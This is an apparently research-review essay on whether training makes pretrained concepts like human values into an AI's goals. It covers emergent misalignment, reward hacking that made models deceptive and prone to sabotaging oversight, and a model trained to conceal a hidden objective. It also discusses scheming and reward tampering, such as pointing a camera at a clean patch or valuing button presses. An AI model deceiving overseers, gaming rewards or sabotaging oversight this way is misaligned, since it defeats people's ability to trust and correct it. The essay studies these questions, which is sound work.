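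"Role" seems to best describe emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This explains why the same insecure code has different effects depending on why the user wants it. It also fits the features for fictional villains and sarcasm. A habit of writing bad code or giving bad advice would not explain answers about AI enslaving humans.

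A role can include goals, since a character who wants power may act to get it. The main experiments don't show models pursuing such goals, because they mostly score single answers to questions, and a model that writes that it would seize power has only described a goal. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing actions when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models didn't become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an open attempt, partly successful judging by the title, to reproduce a related result using programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

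It is also unclear how stable the role is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. A goal should persist when the subject, phrasing or context changes. In Betley and colleagues' tests, most answers were harmless even on the questions chosen to show the effect, which suggests that the character appears only intermittently.

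The evidence for a goal is strongest in the model with the hidden objective, which applied what it had read about reward models across unrelated tasks and kept doing so after it was trained to conceal the objective. But it could also have learned a looser habit, such as including whatever the documents associate with highly rated answers. Researchers could distinguish the two by using new documents to teach the model that reward models now penalise chocolate. The model should then leave chocolate out of its recipes if it is pursuing high scores, but keep adding it if it learned the habit.

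## Arguments over whether having a concept makes it easy to acquire as a goal

Developers who want a model to pursue honesty or human welfare have to rely mostly on examples and ratings. Several writers argue that examples and ratings will be enough, because the model has already learned the concepts in pretraining. Their critics mostly accept that the model has the concepts, but dispute whether this makes them easy to acquire as goals.

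### The optimistic case

Quintin Pope argues that evolution produced proxy drives because rewards for reproduction itself would come too late. Evolution instead rewarded steps towards it, such as sex, which engineers would call reward shaping. Developers have more freedom, and could even run a self-replicating program many times and reward it in proportion to its copies. Pope adds that human values themselves arose through learning from shaped rewards, so such learning should be able to produce them. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he also notes that ancestral humans had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want.

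Pope and Nora Belrose developed the argument in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They reason that children learn their society's values within a few years, so these values can't be very complex. They add that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful (both claims are quoted in Mikhail Samin's 2023 *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*). Beren Millidge likewise argues that models learn human values early in pretraining.

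John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how those values could become a training target. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict whatever they did, so it would contain their values, but nobody could easily point to the part that represents them. Neural networks seem different, since many have a single neuron or direction for "tree". Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a tree that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in the trunk makes no difference to someone across a field, so a network that has to predict efficiently leaves it out. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way. In later comments he was confident that the things people value, such as trees and other people,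 are natural abstractions, but less sure that the values themselves are.

Developers would then train the network on data about what people want. These data would come from a process, such as raters clicking buttons, that is only a proxy for what people value. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the network to learn how that process works, so it will do best by using the model of human values it already has. He gave this a 10–20% chance if the simple representation exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

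Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Selection produced proxy drives because it could neither reward fitness directly nor connect a reward to a learned concept.
2. A pretrained model already represents human values in a form that a simple readout can find.
3. Gradient descent can connect behaviour to any concept the model represents.
4. The training data fit human values better than any rival concept.

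The conclusion is that training will make human values the model's goal. The first premise can't give this conclusion much support, because Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin even though no genome was involved. The other three premises concern learners that already have the concept, unlike those agents.

### Finding a concept without its address

The third premise is a reply to Turner, who argues that a genome can't attach a reward to a concept whose place in the brain isn't predictable. In *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner notes that AI developers start with the same problem. Before training an AI to value trees, they can't write a program that reads the network's activations and counts the trees in its model of the world, because they don't know where the concept will form or how the network will encode it.

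Gradient descent doesn't need to know. Take a readout that computes w·h from an activation h, starts with w = 0, and converts the score into a probability that the example earns a reward. After one step of logistic regression on equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded examples,

w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where η is the step size and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the rewarded and unrewarded examples. This is the difference-of-means direction, and the step finds it wherever it lies. If another network had the same activations rotated by R, the step would give Rw, and every score would stay the same because Rw·Rh = w·h. A genetic circuit that connects to one fixed spot has no such flexibility.

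The genome may have more options than Turner allows. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* suggests that DNA could specify operations on circuits the brain has already learned, such as copying one region's structure into another. But these operations would still refer to regions by position, so they would fail in a brain where the concept is somewhere else. The genome could also encode a few compressed examples of trees and a procedure for finding the cells that respond to them most. This would work much like gradient descent on labelled data.

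Belrose and Pope call AIs "white boxes" because developers can see and change every weight. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares objects that having the weights is hugely different from understanding them. Pope replies in the discussion of *Quick takes* that Soares misunderstood the point. In an exchange below Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Belrose says the advantage is being able to update the AI's circuitry directly.

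The readout above supports Belrose and Pope, because the training step works even if nobody knows what a direction means. Soares's concern matters after training, because the vector μ₊ − μ₋ includes every average difference between rewarded and unrewarded examples, in cues as well as concepts. A developer who can't interpret the weights can't tell which of those differences now controls the model's behaviour. Gradient descent avoids Turner's problem of locating a concept, but the examples still have to determine which concept it finds.

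### Things in the world and functions of the input

Yudkowsky holds that there is no known way to use loss functions and rewards to aim a system at things in the world rather than at functions of its inputs. A reward is always a number calculated from a recording, a sensor reading or a rater's click. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a clean floor can earn the same reward by cleaning the floor or by pointing the camera at a clean patch.

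Networks do represent things that lie behind their inputs. Othello-GPT, trained on lists of moves, represents the state of the board, and GPT-3.5 identified an unnamed city as Paris from its distances to other cities. People also have goals about things they can't sense. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, notes in a comment on Byrnes's essay that humans acquire drives such as empathy and revenge that their reward systems don't hard-code. If Turner is right that the genome can mostly access only sensory signals, a parent's concern for a child on another continent must have developed from rewards for much simpler things.

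So rewards calculated from inputs can produce aims that concern the world. Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about choosing the aim in advance, and nobody chose these aims. Marks adds that many people become addicted, which looks to him like a drive to intervene directly on the reward circuitry. Humans therefore develop both kinds of aim, and developers would need to know what causes each.

### Understanding a value and holding it

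Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the step from the second premise to the conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the online material for their book, argues that a model can learn to predict what people say about betraying a friend without becoming anyone's friend, just as it can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. Samin agrees that a smart AI will easily understand human values, but denies that it will therefore optimise for them.

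Optimists can accept this distinction. In Wentworth's account, pretraining supplies only the understanding, and later training has to supply the caring. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to expect later training to fail, and theirs is based on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. That is too little to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so genes that build genuine friends were a simpler way of producing people who looked like good friends. Gradient descent has far more room. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. A model that size could store a vast number of patterns of friendly conversation without needing a general disposition to be friendly.

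On this argument, the direct access to every weight that optimists say makes concepts easy to reach also makes shallow imitation feasible. But a model with room for special cases won't necessarily learn them. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code had room for a rule about code alone, yet their character changed more broadly. Belrose and Pope make a more general reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the network generalised. They also describe networks that researchers deliberately trained to fit the training data and fail on new data, which shows that such networks exist although ordinary training avoids them.

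These experiments provide limited evidence about goals such as friendliness. They test models on problems from the same source as the training problems, and no other plausible rule gives the same sums as addition. But a disposition to be friendly and a habit of friendly talk produce the same words in most conversations, so testing a model on more conversations of the same kind can't show which one it has learned.

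Belrose and Pope go further and question whether there is anything to find beyond behaviour. They see ascribing a goal to a system as a way of summarising what it does. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If most of the small black dots around it are flies, snapping at dots feeds the frog as well as snapping at flies, and Fodor thought that selection could not settle which of them it aims at. Belrose and Pope answer that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the frog is likely to encounter. That seems right for a frog in its usual surroundings, but throwing lead pellets into its pond would show what it responds to. A developer whose model gains new tools and users every month can't list the situations the model will encounter.

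Learning values early would help only if they survived later training. Samin sees no reason why gradient descent would preserve a network's earlier goals when it builds smarter algorithms, since those algorithms could score well with many goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the optimists by citing findings that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining. But pretraining text also teaches a model how people lie and manipulate, and if tendencies from pretraining persist, the bad ones will be as hard to remove as the good ones.

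### Twenty bits for any concept

Even if training gives a model a goal by selecting one of the model's concepts, it still has to select the intended one. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training would favour goals because they are simple. His analysis suggests that if pointing at any concept adds little complexity, simplicity barely favours the intended goal over rivals such as reward or approval.

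If a model has a million features, specifying one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. Samin guesses that a full description of human values would take less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. Whatever part of that description a model learned in pretraining, later training only has to supply a 20-bit pointer to it. But the model has also learned to describe raters, so pointing to "what raters believe" or "what raters approve of" takes the same 20 bits as pointing to "true".

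A more efficient code would give shorter names to features that the model uses more often. If it used "true" 16 times as often as "what raters believe", the name for "true" would be log₂ 16 = 4 bits shorter. A learner biased towards short descriptions would then start with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of "true", which a few labels can outweigh.

### Labels that favour the wrong target

Suppose raters label 10,000 answers as true or false according to their beliefs, which are wrong about 100 of the answers (1%). A model that learned "what raters believe" would match all 10,000 labels, while a model that learned "true" would match only the 9,900 that are correct. The labels therefore favour "what raters believe", but only because of the 100 mistakes. If the developer checked the facts and corrected those mistakes, the labels would favour "true" instead.

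If the raters also click the wrong button 10% of the time, about 90 of the 100 labels match their beliefs and 10 match the truth. For an ideal statistician who knows the rate of slips ε, each label shifts the odds by log₂((1 − ε)/ε), or 3.17 bits, towards the target it matches. The net shift is 80 × 3.17, or about 254 bits, towards the raters' beliefs, so a 4-bit head start for truth makes no practical difference. About eight disputed answers would cancel even a 20-bit head start, the full number of bits needed to name a feature, and collecting those answers would take about 800 labels.

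The same arithmetic applies to Wentworth's hope that noise will hide the collection process. Let C be the number of extra bits needed to describe that process instead of pointing to human values, and let d be the share of labels on which the two disagree. The evidence for the process outweighs its extra cost after about

n = C / [d(1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε)]

labels. With C = 400 and d = 0.01, this takes about 15,800 labels if 10% contain slips and about 342,000 if 40% do.

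But noise also makes it harder to single out human values. That takes 20 bits, and a label supplies at most 0.53 bits with 10% slips and 0.029 with 40%, so the developer needs at least 38 labels at the lower slip rate and about 690 at the higher one. Wentworth describes a window in which the data are good enough to identify human values but not good enough to reveal the process, and he concedes that it may not exist. The higher slip rate multiplies the number of labels needed to open the window and the number needed to close it by about 20, so the ratio between them barely changes. The window would be wider if the process were hard to describe or rarely differed from human values.

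Unlike an ideal statistician, gradient descent tends to learn first from features with long directions, and the direction that separates truth from popular belief is probably short. A model may therefore see many more than eight mistaken labels before it begins to follow the raters' errors. Marks mentions stopping the training early as a possible solution, but he wants a better argument that the model would be robustly aligned by then. He also writes that "good priors won't save us" if the reward is systematically higher for answers that look good than for answers that are good, which agrees with the calculation.

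When two targets always agree in training, the labels can't distinguish them. Marks imagines a model that learned in pretraining that raters have a thumbs-up button. During fine-tuning, raters press it exactly when they are happy. The model could come to value either their happiness or the button presses, and Marks thinks both would be similarly simple for an AI that knows enough about the world. He also warns that the problem could appear suddenly in larger models, because a model can't pursue button presses until it knows the button exists.

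In *Counting arguments*, Belrose and Pope object to the reasoning that a goal is likely because it is simple. They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient code, then a simple goal is just a likely one, so its simplicity gives no independent reason to expect it. Belrose later acknowledged that the essay treats simplicity in less depth than its main target, the argument that harmful goals are likely because they outnumber harmless ones.

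Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a "goal slot", a separate place that holds its goal while other machinery works out how to achieve it. They quote Millidge, who argues that this separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal. Carlsmith replied that he assumes from the start that the model is goal-directed, which he does not consider innocuous, and then asks which goals it would have.

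Doubt that networks have a goal slot weakens the objection that every concept is equally easy to point to, since a 20-bit pointer is useful only if the network has somewhere to put it. It weakens the optimistic case just as much. Without a goal slot, training has to change many separate habits, and already having the right concept doesn't make all those changes easy.

### Classifying statements and choosing plans

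Let c be the score that a model's internal readout gives for some concept, such as truth. The model can use c to classify a statement or to choose a plan:

label = "true" if c(statement) > 0

choice = the plan a with the highest c(predicted outcome of a)

The second calculation requires the model to predict what each plan would lead to. It also makes errors in c more dangerous, because choosing the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. Suppose one plan in a thousand is bad but gets the top score by mistake. A model that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of encountering at least one such plan. With a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is over 99.99%.

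Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would select something like cleaning the operating room constantly and never performing the operation. They use the example to argue that a system with an explicit inner objective need not scheme to achieve it. It also shows that a concept can be accurate enough to classify past plans and still be a poor guide for choosing new ones.

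To find out whether a model pursues truth, researchers would have to observe its choices when pursuing truth and pursuing approval require different actions. The table shows the expected choices of three kinds of model.

| Situation | Pursues truth | Pursues raters' approval | Only detects truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters will reject the true answer, and the model knows it | Gives the true answer | Gives the answer they expect | Does what training made habitual |
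| The model can check a doubtful claim, but raters won't notice any error | Checks it | Doesn't check | Checks only if training made this habitual |
| The model learns that its usual search tool returns popular errors | Looks for a better tool | Keeps the tool | Keeps the tool unless it has practised switching |

The last row is especially informative if training never involved changing tools. There would be no reason for a habit to appear in the new situation, but a model that pursues truth could work out that a different tool serves its goal. One correct choice could be luck or imitation, so the pattern would have to hold across many subjects and kinds of action.

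Editing activations could provide a more direct test. Researchers could add the truth direction only where the model predicts the result of one plan, and leave the question and the other plans unchanged. If the model then chose that plan more often, the concept would be influencing its choice between outcomes. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar with emotions. They added emotion vectors while Claude read half of the activities in a set, and this changed which activities it preferred. But the researchers had already described the activities, so Claude did not have to come up with a plan or predict its result.
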